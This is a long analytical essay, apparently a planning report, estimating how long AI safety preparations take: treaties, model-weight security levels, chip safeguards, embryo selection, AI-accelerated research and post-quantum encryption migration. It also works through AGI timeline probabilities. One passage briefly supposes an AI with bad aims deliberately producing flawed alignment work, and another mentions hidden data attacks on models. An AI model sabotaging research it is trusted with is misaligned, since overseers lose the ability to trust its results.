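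CFG recommends preparations that will be useful whatever form AI takes: more technical experts inside government, procedures for revising rules quickly, and forecasts precise enough to inform decisions. The history of the IAEA gives this approach some support. The agency was nearly 13 years old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. Its founders had mainly wanted to promote civilian nuclear power and check that countries did not divert it to weapons, but the new treaty could use its organisation and inspection methods.

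The ozone negotiators designed the Montreal Protocol to be revised. It first required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s. It also set up regular scientific reviews and let members tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without ratifying a new treaty each time. By 1992 they had agreed to end production almost completely by 1996. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests a similar approach, with countries agreeing on AI restrictions first and settling the exact conditions for relaxing them later, after seeing how the restrictions affect safety research.

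Capacity can go out of date too. The IAEA's inspectors concentrated on the sites that countries declared, and after the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly next door to buildings they had visited. The agency took six years, until 1997, to agree on a model for stronger inspections, but a new agency would have had to recruit staff first. Building the tools early also carries risks. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could leak secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power. A planner who is unsure what form AI will take can still hire the experts and fund the pilots now, and set the numerical limits closer to the date of need.

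## Estimating lead times for technical work

Nobody has yet made transformative AI safe, so estimates of how long the technical work takes must rely on comparable projects and engineers' judgement. They range from about a year for basic security at an AI company to more than 25 years for a plan that depends on children growing up. The time saved by extra money and staff ranges from a great deal to hardly any, depending on the work.

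### What more researchers can shorten

Work is parallel when people can do the parts side by side, and serial when each step has to wait for the one before. A hundred people can check a thousand AI conversations for signs of deception in an afternoon. But a team that needs the result of a six-month experiment before it can design the next one has to wait six months, however many colleagues join. For a project with both kinds of work:

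time needed = serial years + (parallel person-years ÷ number of researchers)

A project that needs six years of serial work and 60 person-years of parallel work takes 12 years with 10 researchers, 7 years with 60, and slightly over 6 years with 600.

*A note about differential technological development*, by the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, applies this idea to alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. In Soares's toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years. A team of 180 could do 900 of them in five years. The other 100 consist of four lines of thought that each take 25 years, and extra staff can't speed up any of them. If AGI is 26 years away, a discovery that brings it two years closer leaves only 24 years, which is too short for those four lines of thought, even if the discovery also does all 900 person-years of parallel work.

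Soares invented the numbers to make the argument clear. He claims that observing how existing models behave is mostly parallel work, while finding the right concepts is mostly serial. Einstein needed about eight years to get from the first idea of general relativity to the final equations, and a thousand assistants would probably not have cut that to one year. In the worst case, Soares argues, a field has to wait for a new generation of researchers who learned the old framework young enough to replace it.

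Adding skilled researchers may not shorten alignment work proportionally. Newcomers often start a new line of research instead of joining an existing one, so four times as many of them would not finish the work in a quarter of the time. But more lines of research make it more likely that one of them will turn out to be short.

### How long research has taken before

The typical American PhD takes about seven years from the start of graduate school, according to the US National Science Foundation's surveys of new doctorates. A funder who pays for new students in autumn 2027 should therefore expect most of them to finish around 2034, though many will publish useful work earlier. British doctorates usually take three or four years.

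A new field takes longer. Post-quantum cryptography is a good comparison for AI safety because its researchers were also preparing for a machine that might arrive at any time or never. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. Researchers held the first conference on replacements in 2006. The US standards agency, NIST, asked for candidates in 2016 and published its first finished standards in August 2024, 30 years after Shor's result and 18 years after the conference.

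Much of the delay before 2016 came from a lack of urgency, so a field with more money and a closer deadline could move faster. The eight years that followed would be riskier to shorten, because cryptographers spent them trying to break one another's designs. In 2022, two researchers broke a surviving candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. Its designers had submitted it nearly five years earlier, so a shorter competition might have approved it.

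Safety methods for AI have sometimes reached users sooner. The best-documented case is learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, using about 900 human judgements |
| September 2019 | OpenAI applies the method to a language model |
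| September 2020 | OpenAI trains a model whose summaries people prefer to human-written ones |
| January 2022 | OpenAI makes models trained this way the default for its business customers |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback took about four and a half years to go from first paper to routine use, and ChatGPT brought it to the public ten months later. The full lead time was longer, because researchers had trained simpler programs with human feedback in the 2000s. The method also made models much easier to sell, so a safety method that costs money and adds nothing customers notice will probably take longer, unless a regulator requires it. The problem remained unsolved even after the method was in routine use, because it rewards answers people approve of, including some that are wrong.

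### Protecting model weights from states

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions, and the developer cannot take them back. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with about 30 experts to define five levels of protection. A company at Security Level 1 (SL1) can probably stop amateurs, one at SL3 should stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, and one at SL5 should stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states.

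RAND judged that companies could carry out most of the urgent basic measures within about a year. These include moving every copy of the model weights to a few monitored systems and cutting the number of people with access. RAND considered Security Level 5 (SL5) impossible in 2024 and suggested the necessary measures might take five years to develop and install. On that estimate, work that began at once would have finished in mid-2029.

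One of those measures is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the building. At 10 kilobytes a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than three years. Engineers have to build the limit into the hardware, because a capable attacker could switch off a software limit. They then have to reorganise the company's research to work within the limit.

The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the Level 3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Five years is therefore a rough central guess in a range that runs from "already done" to "never".

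A task force of security engineers, including staff from the leading AI companies, has set a newer target date. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could then implement it within six months of deciding to. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The date is consistent with RAND's estimate of five years, but it is only a target, and the March 2026 draft is version 0.1.

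The draft covers just the requirements that take years to prepare:

- **Buildings.** The rooms need continuous walls, interlocking doors and shielding against radio signals that could reveal what the computers are doing.
- **Chips.** Buyers have to ask for security features before "tapeout", when the designer sends the finished design to the factory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for some protections.
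- **People.** Companies need a way to vet staff, and may need the government's help because they can't investigate people as thoroughly as a security agency can.
- **Data.** Everything that enters the secure network needs screening for hidden attacks on the models, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

Construction firms can estimate how long a shielded building takes. But the screening needs a research breakthrough, so the upper end of the estimate is much less certain.

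Companies also have reason to delay the work. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on data leaving each site might make it impossible to train one model across distant data centres. A company that accepted this alone could fall behind its rivals. IFP, a Washington think tank, therefore wants the US government to lead, first with small pilot sites that run finished models, then with full-scale secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. General standards are also at an early stage. NIST was taking comments on a draft framework until 25 September 2026, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

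Even if a model's weights are perfectly guarded, an engineer can remember the idea behind a better training method and take it elsewhere. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) examined how to protect such ideas from states. It found that doing so could require isolated sites and limits on staff travel, and that some of these measures would need years of preparation.

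The task force's main use case is a company close to automating all of its AI research. The closest published milestone to this is the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo's inputs place in spring 2028. If that forecast is right, work that finishes in 2028 or 2029 has no slack. A planner who expects automated research in the 2040s has more than a decade to finish the work, though a state could steal valuable models well before then.

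### Safeguards built into chips

A secure processor fitted beside an AI chip could record the chip's work for inspectors or block jobs that broke an agreement. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to five years for newly designed chips. Unlike most such estimates, theirs includes the time needed for those chips to replace the world's existing stock. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a slower estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four more years for wide deployment.

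The time that replacement takes accounts for much of the gap between these estimates. Owners keep ordinary infrastructure for decades, but the stock of AI computing power grows so fast that new chips soon outweigh everything before them. If it grows by the same factor every year and nobody retires a chip:

share held by older chips = 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor)^years

If total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than two years old provide 1 ÷ 2.5², or 16%, of it. This estimate assumes that every new chip has the safeguard from the first day.

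Epoch AI's figure of about 2.5-fold growth a year since 2024 measures the computing power added each quarter. The total stock would settle at the same growth rate only if additions kept growing steadily for several years. Direct figures for the stock are slightly higher. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports 2.6-fold growth in a year, and two years at that rate would put the older chips' share at 15%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and two years at that rate would put the share at 11%. Retirements would lower the share a little further, though few chips are retired within two years, since Epoch AI puts their typical lifespan at three to six. The 16% is therefore about right for now, and perhaps slightly high.

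It would be wrong for a world in which growth had slowed, as Erdil expects.

| Yearly growth of the stock | Older chips' share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 33% | 11% | 4% | 1% |
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 6% | 3% |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 44% | 30% | 20% |

At 1.5-fold growth, four years for wide deployment looks reasonable or even optimistic, and owners would get rid of most of the remaining old chips only as they wore out. If development takes 18 months to four years and replacement takes two to four years, the whole job takes three and a half to eight years. Work begun now would finish between mid-2030 and the end of 2034.

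A small share can still be a lot of computing power. If nobody has scrapped any chips, the 16% equals the world's entire stock two years earlier, and a government that hid part of it could train a powerful model in secret. Better algorithms would also let it do more with those chips each year. Safeguards on new chips therefore have to be combined with a register of the old ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that delay enlarges the pool of chips without safeguards, so it favors mechanisms that don't need a major redesign. At current growth, a one-year delay multiplies that pool by about 2.5.

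The safeguards also have to reach every important manufacturer. According to Epoch AI, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. American designers could build the safeguards into most of the stock, but Huawei would have to add them to its own chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that governments can impose such requirements only while a few firms make nearly all the advanced chips. If manufacturing spreads during the 2030s, a safeguard that is ready in 2035 may come too late for governments to require it, even if transformative AI is still 15 years away.

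### Raising human intelligence

Some people who think alignment depends on rare insights want to increase the number of people capable of having them. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an alignment researcher who later founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, is one of the main advocates. Benson-Tilsen argues that the hardest ideas have to come one after another from a few exceptional thinkers, so hiring more ordinary researchers barely helps. Benson-Tilsen also doubts that anyone is close to aligning AGI, and wants some people to work on projects that would bring benefits only in 20 to 50 years.

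Fertility clinics can already estimate traits from embryos' DNA so that parents can choose among them, but the gain in intelligence is small. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimated that picking the best of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points with the genetic scores then available. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated in 2014 that the same choice could add around 11.5 points with far better scores. Larger gains would require editing many genes at once or selecting over several generations of embryos in a laboratory. Selecting over generations depends on making eggs from ordinary cells, which scientists have done with mouse cells but not yet with human cells.

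If a programme began in 2030 with methods that already worked, the first children would be born in 2031 and turn 18 in 2049. A few prodigies might contribute by 2050, but those who took the usual route through university and a doctorate would start independent research around 2057. Ten years of laboratory work before the first births would delay that to 2067. An equal-weight average of Kokotajlo's forecast and the expert panel's gives about a 36% chance that AGI arrives after 2050 or never, so even the fastest version of the programme would probably come too late.

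Critics also think the plan is wrong in itself. The children can't consent to it, and genes that affect one trait usually affect others. For example, variants associated with more years of education are also associated with a slightly higher risk of anorexia. Editing embryos could also cause unintended changes that pass to later generations. A Chinese court imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui in 2019 after he created the first gene-edited babies, and dozens of countries forbid the practice. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century under laws meant to improve the population, and many people see any programme to raise intelligence as a return to that thinking. Even if the choice stayed with parents, wealthy families would probably benefit first and others might feel pressure to follow.

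There are practical objections too. Genetic scores work less well for people without European ancestry, because most of the underlying studies recruited Europeans. A high IQ doesn't guarantee original work. And the children might choose unrelated careers, or join an AI company and bring AGI closer.

Supporters answer that voluntary choice by parents differs greatly from sterilisation by the state, that the same techniques could prevent disease, and that nobody would oblige the children to work on AI. Some also hope to avoid the wait by enhancing adults with gene therapy or brain implants, but no such method has yet produced a large gain in general intelligence. Ethics aside, the proposal's value depends on AGI arriving late. It could be worth a great deal if AGI came in 2070, but almost nothing if it came in 2035.

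### If AI does the research

All these estimates assume that people do most of the work. Many researchers expect AI to take over this work, which would make much of today's effort redundant. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes the view that most of the safety work that matters will happen at "crunch time", just before the most powerful systems arrive, and that work done now is marginal.

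Current evidence supports this view. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. AI has also made advances in mathematics that look like the slow conceptual work Soares had in mind. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem from 2002 about the limits of computation. According to Scott Aaronson's post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. Planners can no longer assume that deep ideas must take people decades.

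AI can also shorten serial work, which extra staff can't. A model that works ten times as fast as a person finishes a chain of reasoning in a tenth of the time. Running a thousand copies of a model, like adding staff, speeds up only the parts that can be done in parallel.

The effect on a whole project depends on how much of it AI can speed up. Suppose that a share *f* of the lead time *L* goes *s* times faster:

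new lead time = L × (1 − f + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much extra processors speed up a program. If a 15-year project spends 60% of its time on research and AI makes that research ten times faster, the new lead time is 15 × (0.4 + 0.06), or 6.9 years. The table shows lead times for the same project with different research shares and speedups.

| Share AI can speed up | 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
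|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.8 years | 11.0 years | 10.5 years |
| 60% | 10.5 years | 6.9 years | 6.1 years |
| 90% | 8.3 years | 2.9 years | 1.6 years |

For the middle project, increasing AI's speedup from 10 times to 100 times saves only about ten months, while raising the share of the work that AI speeds up from 60% to 90% saves four years. Someone who wants to shorten the lead time should therefore look for the steps that AI can't yet speed up, and worry less about how capable the AI will become.

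Anthropic's 26% isn't a direct estimate of *f*, because it measures a share of the company's work, which may differ from the share of project time. If the two shares were equal and the work Claude led took no time, projects would take 74% as long as before. METR found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had nearly doubled in speed, which suggests a larger effect, though still well short of a tenfold speedup. The effect may be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

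Trials are hard to speed up because researchers have to wait for the results. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only that December, after the company had tested it on tens of thousands of people and built up production. Construction has similar limits. AI can improve the plans for a shielded data centre, but the concrete still has to set and the power company still has to connect the building. Childhood is the extreme case, because AI can't shorten the 18 years it takes a child to reach adulthood.

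Deciding whether to trust the results also takes time. A computer can check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis line by line, but no program can check whether a powerful model will behave well when nobody is watching. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, distinguishes empirical alignment research, which people can evaluate much like other science, from conceptual research, which they often have to evaluate mostly by thinking about it. Carlsmith is hopeful that safely automating the empirical part would help with the conceptual part. Until then, a company that used AI to produce ten years of conceptual work in a month would still need people to decide whether to believe it. An AI with bad aims might also have reasons to get that work wrong.

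AI that does alignment research ten times faster can probably speed up ordinary AI research too, which would bring forward the date by which the alignment work is needed. Soares expects only a few years between the first weak AGI and the point of no return. If so, lead times will shrink when there is little spare time left.

How much time an early start saves depends on the order of the work. Suppose the 15-year project's six years of construction and trials can't begin until its nine years of research are finished, and that AI able to do the research ten times faster arrives in four years. If everyone waits for the AI, the project finishes 10.9 years from now. If people start the research today, it finishes in 10.5 years. Four years of human research save about five months, so in this case the crunch-time view is nearly right.

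If the slow work doesn't depend on the research, builders and trial staff can start now and finish in six years, and AI can complete the research in the meantime. This cuts almost five years from the 10.9 years, and nearly all of the saving comes from work that AI could not have sped up. Early research can still be valuable when people can use it to decide what to build or to check what AI produces later.

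The same reasoning applies to the three long items. The middle columns are rough guesses, and each lead time starts when serious work begins.

| Work | Lead time without a speed-up | Part that AI could do 10 times faster | New lead time | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 security | 5 years | 2.5 years of software and hardware design | About 2.8 years | Construction, vetting staff |
| Chip safeguards | 6 years | 2 years of design and testing | About 4.2 years | Manufacture, replacing old chips |
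| Human intelligence enhancement | 37 years | 10 years of laboratory work | 28 years | Pregnancy, childhood, education |

Even the laboratory work on enhancement might be hard to speed up, because scientists would want to follow the first children for years before offering the method widely. Companies and governments already know how to do most of the slow parts of security and chip work. They can order shielded buildings, start vetting staff and put security features into the next chip contract without waiting for better AI.

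## Working out when the work must start

Some steps will stay slow however good AI becomes, so a planner needs to know the last date on which they can begin. If the date of need is fixed, this takes one subtraction:

latest start = date of need − lead time

Slack is zero on that day.

### Counting back through a project

For a project with several steps, the planner repeats the subtraction for each step, beginning with the last. The middle case for an AI treaty had five years of research, six years of negotiation, six months for ratification and one year to install the equipment. If governments need the treaty working by the start of 2038, Ord's median year, installation must begin by the start of 2037, ratification by mid-2036 and negotiation by mid-2030.

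Research can run alongside the talks and takes a year less, so it could wait until mid-2031 without making the treaty late. Each year the talks are delayed past mid-2030 delays the treaty by a year. If the governments refuse to talk until the research is finished, the researchers should have started in mid-2025.

### Mosca's inequality

The best-known use of this rule is for replacing encryption before a large quantum computer can break it. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised a test of whether an organisation has left the change too late. It is already late if:

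years the data must stay secret + years the migration takes > years until the break

The secrecy years count because spies can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until a quantum computer can read them. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". An email sent the day before the migration ends still has the old encryption. If it must stay secret for ten years, the migration has to end at least ten years before the break. Mosca's inequality is therefore the latest-start rule with an earlier date of need:

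latest start = year of the break − years of secrecy − years of migration

The date when work must start varies widely between organisations. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts the secrecy period for payment-card data at 5 to 10 years, and the time to migrate it on cloud systems at up to two years. American national security information has secrecy tiers of 25, 50 and 75 years, and industrial equipment with built-in computers can take 10 to 20 years or more to replace.

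If the break comes in 2040, a card company at the top of both ranges could start as late as 2028. An agency with 25-year secrets on equipment that takes ten years to replace would have needed to start in 2005, a year before researchers held the first conference on replacement methods. The agency still has good reason to migrate now. It can't recover messages that spies have already copied, but each system it changes will protect whatever passes through it afterwards.

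Digital signatures, which prove who issued a document or a software update, are mostly easier to protect in time. A forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery, so the sum doesn't include years of secrecy. Hardware is an exception if its method of checking signatures can't be changed later. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wants buyers to give such equipment priority. The owner of a device that will be in use for 20 years should count those years in much the same way as years of secrecy.

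### The encryption deadlines in December 2026

The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, set dates for the federal government's most sensitive civilian systems. In October 2026, Moody, Perlner and colleagues completed a wider schedule for the standards agency NIST in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. Britain has similar dates.

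| Date | What should have happened |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2030 | Sensitive US federal systems use new methods to agree secret keys |
| After 2030 | NIST "deprecates" the old methods, so organisations use them at their own risk |
| 1 January 2031 | British organisations have finished their most urgent work |
| 31 December 2031 | Sensitive US federal systems use new digital signatures |
| 2035 | The US government and British organisations have finished migrating |
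| After 2035 | NIST's standards no longer allow the old methods |

These dates are tight. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST found that earlier encryption migrations took 10 to 20 years from the publication of a standard to full use. The first new standards were published in August 2024, so at that pace this migration would finish between 2034 and 2044. Agencies can meet the 2035 target only if they move about as fast as the fastest earlier migration. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) cites an October report in which Congress's audit office found that agencies had not prepared adequately and, for example, had not identified all their vulnerable systems.

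Two pieces of news then made the schedule look even slower. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack, discovered by an internal Claude model, on the kind of mathematics behind two of the new standards. A panel of 21 cryptographers concluded that the attack would need more computing power than known attacks to work against the standards themselves. On 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to speed up at once.

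An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that this discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's papers, but would not say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). If an ordinary computer is enough, many organisations have been wrong to watch for the arrival of a capable quantum computer. The "years until the break" in Mosca's inequality should run until the first practical attack of any kind.

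The American and British dates had not changed as of 5 December. NIST (2026) remains confident in its new standards and wants organisations to speed up their migration "aggressively". Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST will publish an earlier timetable for retiring the old methods but has given no new dates. The NCSC told organisations to keep to its existing timetable. Google had already set a target of 2029, as MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses* notes.

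An organisation that can't finish the migration sooner can still do parts of it earlier. The iTnews article *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* quotes NSA advice that updating the software that secures web connections often reduces risk immediately through a change of settings. Replacing old hardware will take years, but a buyer can put the new requirements into this month's contracts.

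### Replacing the date with probabilities

Someone who is sure of a deadline could delay starting for several years and still finish in time, but then miss it by waiting one more year. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) examined how long the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Ethereum would need to change their encryption. If they started in 2026, they would finish between about 2029 and 2031, well before a quantum computer arrived, even if that happened as early as 2035. The only case that failed combined such an early arrival with a start delayed until around 2033.

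Nobody is sure of the date, however. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, put the chance that someone would break a standard form of encryption at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. *GAUGE* (2026) does the sum with a full range of dates. If organisations work to the 2035 deadline and take three years to migrate, data that must stay secret for five years has about an 18% chance of exposure. The chance is about 83% for data that must stay secret for 30 years, so a single national deadline can't suit both.

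According to work by Baradziej, summarised in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026), experts recommend different times to migrate because they differ on three choices: how to represent the break date, how heavily to discount future losses, and whether the harm happens when a spy copies a message or only when the spy can read it.

A project that prepares for AGI helps only if AGI arrives after the project is finished, and only if it arrives at all. For arrivals this century:

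chance of being in time = chance of AGI before 2100 − chance of AGI before the finish

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel supplies the probabilities. Once converted to remove the assumption that AGI comes before 2100, they are 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. A 15-year project that starts in 2027 finishes in 2042, three years into the 11-year gap between the first two dates. A straight line between them gives:

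chance of AGI by 2042 = 20% + (3 ÷ 11) × 20% ≈ 25%

The project therefore has about a 25% chance of being too late and a 55% chance (80% − 25%) of being in time. In the other 20% of cases AGI doesn't arrive this century.

### The cost of delay

If the same project starts in 2037, it finishes in 2052. The chance that AGI comes first rises to about 43%, and the chance of being in time falls from 55% to 37%. If the project would do the same amount of good however long after its completion AGI arrived, a ten-year delay reduces its expected value by nearly a third. The table repeats the calculation for other lead times. For dates before 2039, it assumes that the chance AGI has arrived rises in a straight line from zero in spring 2026.

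| Lead time | In time if started in 2027 | In time if started in 2037 | Value lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 71% | 55% | 23% |
| 15 years | 55% | 37% | 32% |
| 25 years | 37% | 24% | 36% |

The chance of finishing before AGI arrives falls gradually, with each year of delay lowering it by the probability that AGI arrives in that extra year. For the 15-year project due to start in 2027, a one-year delay moves the finish from 2042 to 2043 and lowers the chance by slightly under two percentage points. A drop that small is easy to ignore in any one budget, so an institution could put off the same project ten times.

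The loss also becomes harder to see as time passes. A planner who reaches 2037 without AGI can rule out all earlier dates, which held about 17% of the panel's probability. If the planner has learned nothing else, the project's chance of being in time is then 37% ÷ 83%, or about 45%. This looks better than today's 37% because the planner no longer counts the cases in which waiting made the project too late.

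But a planner who waits might learn how to design a better project, and never has to pay for it if AGI arrives before 2037. Ignoring the money saved, the later version would have to be about one and a half times as good to make up for the drop in probability from 55% to 37%. A planner who expects to improve the project that much by waiting should wait, or start with a cheap pilot and delay the expensive part.

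### The same project on a much earlier forecast

The result is very different with Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts. Kokotajlo gives a 24% chance that it arrives after January 2037 and a slightly over 10% chance that it arrives after 2050. The 15-year project finishes between those dates, so its chance of finishing in time is between 10% and 24%. Interpolating by eye gives about 19%. These figures include the chance that such AI never arrives, so they are slightly too high.

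They may also be out of date. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

A long project can still beat a quick one if it would do enough good when it succeeds. The planner can work out how much better it must be:

times better needed = quick project's chance of being in time ÷ long project's chance

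A two-year project that starts in January 2027 finishes at the end of the current presidential term, so it has a 72% chance of being in time under Kokotajlo's forecast and about a 76% chance under the panel's.

| Forecast | Two-year project in time | 15-year project in time | How much better the long project must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 76% | 55% | 1.4 times |
| Equal weights | 74% | 37% | 2 times |
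| Kokotajlo | 72% | 10–24% | 3 to 7 times |

A funder who accepts the panel's forecast could choose the long project even if its advantage were modest. A funder who accepts Kokotajlo's would want an exceptional advantage, such as that of a verification system that rival governments would trust for decades over a report that officials might read once. The comparison assumes that the projects cost the same and leaves out how neglected each kind of work is, which also affects how to divide a budget.

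The two forecasts also differ on which project loses more from delay. On the panel's figures, a year's delay reduces the value of the two-year project by about 2% and that of the 15-year project by about 3%. On Kokotajlo's figures, the two-year project loses roughly an eighth of its value and the 15-year project about a twentieth. People who expect AI very soon should therefore hurry most with work they could finish in a year or two. Their long projects are useful mainly if AI arrives later than they expect, and in that case a year's delay matters less.

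### Ord's book

Ord applied the same reasoning to a personal decision. After publishing *The Precipice*, a book about the largest risks to humanity, Ord thought another book wouldn't be worthwhile because transformative AI was too close. Ord retracts that view in the essay for Forethought. If a book takes five years to write and has a one in five chance of coming out too late, it still keeps 80% of the value it would have if it were certain to come out in time.

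A 20% discount is smaller than many of the other uncertainties about a book, such as whether anyone will read it. But Ord's conclusion depends on his own forecast. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, a book begun in January 2027 would have a 50% to 63% chance of being too late, and would keep only 37% to 50% of its value. That might still be enough to justify the book for a writer with one very good idea and no comparable alternative.

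Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. Ord's forecast gives a ten-year project about a 60% chance of paying off in time, so it would need to be about 1.7 times as good as something that paid off immediately.

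Some slow projects beat that easily because they grow. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and Ord credits them with thousands of times the impact of a single donor. This example was chosen in hindsight because it succeeded, and most new organisations never grow like that. A planner who expects similar growth should first multiply it by the chance that it happens.

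### Common errors and how to spot them

A planner who treats the median as a deadline usually writes a plan with a single year and no probabilities, and counts projects due just before that year as useful and those due just after it as pointless. The panel's overall median is about 2057, but a project that finishes in 2056 has a 32% chance of being in time and one that finishes in 2058 has a 29% chance, so finishing just before the median rather than just after it makes little difference. The same mistake with Kokotajlo's median of 2030 would lead a funder to reject every five-year project, including those that would be worth ten times as much as the alternatives.

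If someone reads a conditional forecast as an unconditional one, their chances of "late" and "in time" will add up to 100%, leaving no room for the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive. If they used the panel's headline dates this way, the 15-year project would seem to have a 32% chance of being late and a 68% chance of being in time, instead of 25% and 55%. Both chances are too high by a quarter. The error cancels out in a comparison between two projects that matter only if AGI arrives, but not if the alternative is a hospital, which people will need either way.

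Lead times that leave out overruns often match an official timetable exactly, such as the EU's original dates for high-risk AI. If the 15-year project takes 20 years, it finishes in 2047 and its chance of being in time drops from 55% to 45%. A planner who thinks the two durations equally likely should average the two chances to get 50%. Adding a few spare years to the plan would not have the same effect, because it makes the finish later without making the work any faster, so the spare years have to come from an earlier start.

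Partial results are also easy to overlook, and a plan that shows no benefit until the final year is a sign that this has happened. Suppose the 15-year project delivers 30% of its value after five years, perhaps as a register of AI chips, and the rest at the end. On the panel's figures, this raises its expected value from 55% to about 60% of what it would be worth if it were certain to finish in time. On Kokotajlo's figures, the expected value rises from about 19% to about 27%, an increase of two-fifths. People with short timelines therefore gain the most from rearranging a long project so that some of it works early.

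Not every project can be rearranged in this way. Changing the encryption on half of an agency's systems protects that half, but a treaty may protect nobody if only one of two rivals has ratified it.

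## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

A funder can usually back more than one project, and has more to compare than each project's chance of finishing in time. Money for work aimed at an early arrival may do more good because hardly anyone else will get to that work before the deadline, while funding aimed at a late arrival may do more because it has decades to attract other money. Researchers use the term "leverage" for how much good a unit of effort does if AI arrives at a given time, regardless of how likely that time is.

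### Which work gains from waiting

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group, Ord asked how the value of an hour's work on the largest risks depends on when someone does it. The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. A researcher who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn afterwards that the danger lay elsewhere, that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Someone who started later would have known better what to work on.

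Other work is worth more when done early, including course setting, self-improvement and growth. Course setting means finding out whether a field is heading the wrong way, and an earlier correction prevents more wasted work. Self-improvement includes training, better management and political influence, provided the gains last and are easy to maintain. Growth means using effort now to produce more effort later. Money in the stock market might take two or three decades to double after inflation, but Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people early on could well lead to a hundred hours of work later. However, growing too fast can dilute a movement's aims or make it collapse.

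Serial work benefits from an early start too. Ord was least sure about this benefit, since examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. But the lead times for treaties and secure data centres suggest that some projects need much longer.

Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while early work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much. Some early research is an exception because it helps to show whether a risk is real, makes the subject respectable in universities, or gives donors something to look at. Ord advised concentrating on growth, self-improvement and course setting for about a decade, then moving towards direct research.

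That decade ended in 2024. The median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040 among the experts Ord cited, and 2050 among the most eminent of them. A planner who accepts the expert panel's 2050 today still has 23 years, and could give nearly the same advice again. For someone who accepts Kokotajlo's 2030, it is already time for direct work, because a student recruited this year would still be at university when AI arrived.

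### Two models of where extra work counts most

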